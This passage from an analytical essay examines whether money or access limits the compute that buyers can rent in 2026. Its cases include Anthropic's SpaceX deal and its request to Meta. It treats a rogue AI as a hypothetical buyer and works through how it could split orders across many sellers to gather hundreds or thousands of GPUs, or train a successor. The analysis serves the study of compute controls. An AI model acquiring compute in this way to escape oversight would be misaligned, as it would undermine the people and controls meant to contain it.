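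Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading laboratories. A month earlier, Nishball and colleagues called financing one of the most significant obstacles to making large amounts of compute widely available. These claims are compatible because they concern different buyers. Google and Broadcom backed Anthropic, but most start-ups have no comparable backer.

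Lenders promised money faster than the machines arrived. They release the TPU loans in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The data-centre loans came before construction began. Claude Code's success had left Anthropic short of compute and contributed to frequent outages, according to Hindustan Times.

Anthropic therefore looked for machines that were already running. In late March 2026 its co-founder Tom Brown visited Musk, who had publicly criticised Anthropic, at xAI's offices to negotiate. In May the company announced a deal for more than 300 megawatts of SpaceX's capacity. At SemiAnalysis' ratio of 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts, that is enough for about 144,000 GPUs.

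Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, and either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The full monthly fee was about a third of Anthropic's revenue at the time. In the share-sale filing that disclosed the deal, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was providing access to "select compute capacity" while it trained its own Grok 5 at one of the same sites.

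Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also phoned Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, to ask for computing capacity. Meta debated the request and decided against it for the time being. Nobody has reported what Anthropic offered, so a higher bid might have changed the decision. But Meta competes with Anthropic and could use the chips itself, so it had reasons to refuse even a good price.

The two negotiations support different sides of the debate. With SpaceX, money bought roughly 100,000 GPUs or more in about two months, far faster than anyone could normally have built a data centre for them. But a buyer that could raise tens of billions of dollars got nothing from Meta. So few owners could sell compute at this scale that one owner's decision can determine whether a buyer gets it.

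The limit may already have loosened. Anthropic's commitment to SpaceX has grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments due to reach $3.1 billion a month. But in November Sen relayed a report that Anthropic would not renew its lease on the 50,000 H200s. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) says Anthropic executives had told analysts that the SpaceX agreements would not run beyond the second quarter of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and might want another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic was asking its rivals for compute in the spring, but if its executives are right, it expected to need less of theirs a year later.

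### Many small rentals instead of one large one

A buyer that can't get 1,000 GPUs from one seller could try to rent 125 eight-GPU servers from many sellers. This works well for running copies of the AI, which don't need a fast link to each other.

Musk said SpaceX was desperate to rent capacity elsewhere to run its Grok chatbot, so that it could keep the unrented part of its Colossus 2 cluster for training.

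Training slows down because the servers have to keep exchanging corrections to the model. A model with 40 billion parameters is small enough to train on one server. If it is copied to many servers in different data centres, and each server sends two bytes per parameter after every step, each transfer is 80 gigabytes and takes 80 seconds over the 1-gigabyte-per-second connection in Wijk's example. If the computing for each step takes 20 seconds (an invented figure), the GPUs sit idle 80% of the time, and the buyer pays for five hours of GPU time to get one hour of work.

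The servers would waste much less time if they exchanged corrections less often. With an exchange every 500 steps, they would compute for 10,000 seconds and then wait for 80, which is less than 1% of the time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same amount of computing. Each copy must also fit on one server, and training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, which rules out the largest models unless the buyer can rent groups of connected servers. Better methods for training across several sites would make small rentals more useful to a rogue AI, and Sastry and colleagues expected this trend, among others, to weaken controls on compute.

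Small rentals also cost more per GPU. SpaceX's November cut, from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12, brought small customers closer to what major ones had been paying, so small customers had been paying at least 25% more. If Musk is right that small deployments are getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters get more expensive, some small buyers may now pay less per GPU than large ones. EconoTimes notes that his claim about rising prices covers tightly connected clusters, not every large deployment.

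A buyer that splits its order among sellers can still rent only as many GPUs as they have free in total. In an invented example, half of 100 sellers are sold out and the rest each have two eight-GPU servers free. The buyer could rent 800 GPUs, far more than the 16 available from any one seller but still short of 1,000. If all 100 sellers had ten free servers each, the total would be 8,000 GPUs. In a shortage, the buyer would also compete for those machines with everyone else who had failed to get a cluster, including the big laboratories, which have been renting on shorter contracts to supplement their own.

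A buyer that took all the spare servers would raise the price of additional ones, as the million copies in the growth model would. It would also have many more suppliers to pay and machines to maintain. Richard Ngo's point about scrutiny applies here too.

For a rogue AI, splitting would therefore extend the range in which money is the main limit from a few servers to perhaps hundreds or thousands of GPUs, depending on the market. It would help much less if the AI wanted to train a successor to compete with the leading laboratories.

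### Scale and market together

The final table gives the likely binding limit for an unknown buyer whose income covers the monthly rent for each amount of compute. That condition matters because the buyer with $1 million a month would run out of money before it reached 1,000 GPUs at either price, even if every seller accepted it as a customer.

The ratings describe how well the evidence supports each answer. They are lowest where the answer depends on how sellers treat strangers, which nobody has recorded systematically. "Shortage" means conditions like those of spring and summer 2026.

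| GPUs | Glut | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Money. Strong evidence: posted hourly prices and many sellers with free machines | Access while hourly machines are sold out, and money when some come free. Weak: nobody counted the failed requests |
| 64 | Money. Strong: two neoclouds could often deliver 128 GPUs within two days | Access, as a wait of several months. Moderate: one well-connected firm's search in March 2026 |
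| 1,000 | Money. Moderate: cloud companies' reservation limits and Epoch AI's estimate | Money, as savings for a deposit of 30–100%, followed by a wait. Moderate: reports about start-ups, but none about strangers |
| 10,000 | Access, as a wait of about half a year and a choice of very few sellers. Moderate: experience of known companies | Access, as a longer wait and a need for credit or a guarantor. Moderate for known companies, weak for strangers |
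| 100,000 | Access, as one to two years of construction. Moderate: few cases, and Colossus took only 122 days | Access, since the quickest route is an existing cluster whose owner chooses the tenant. Strong for Anthropic, untested for strangers |
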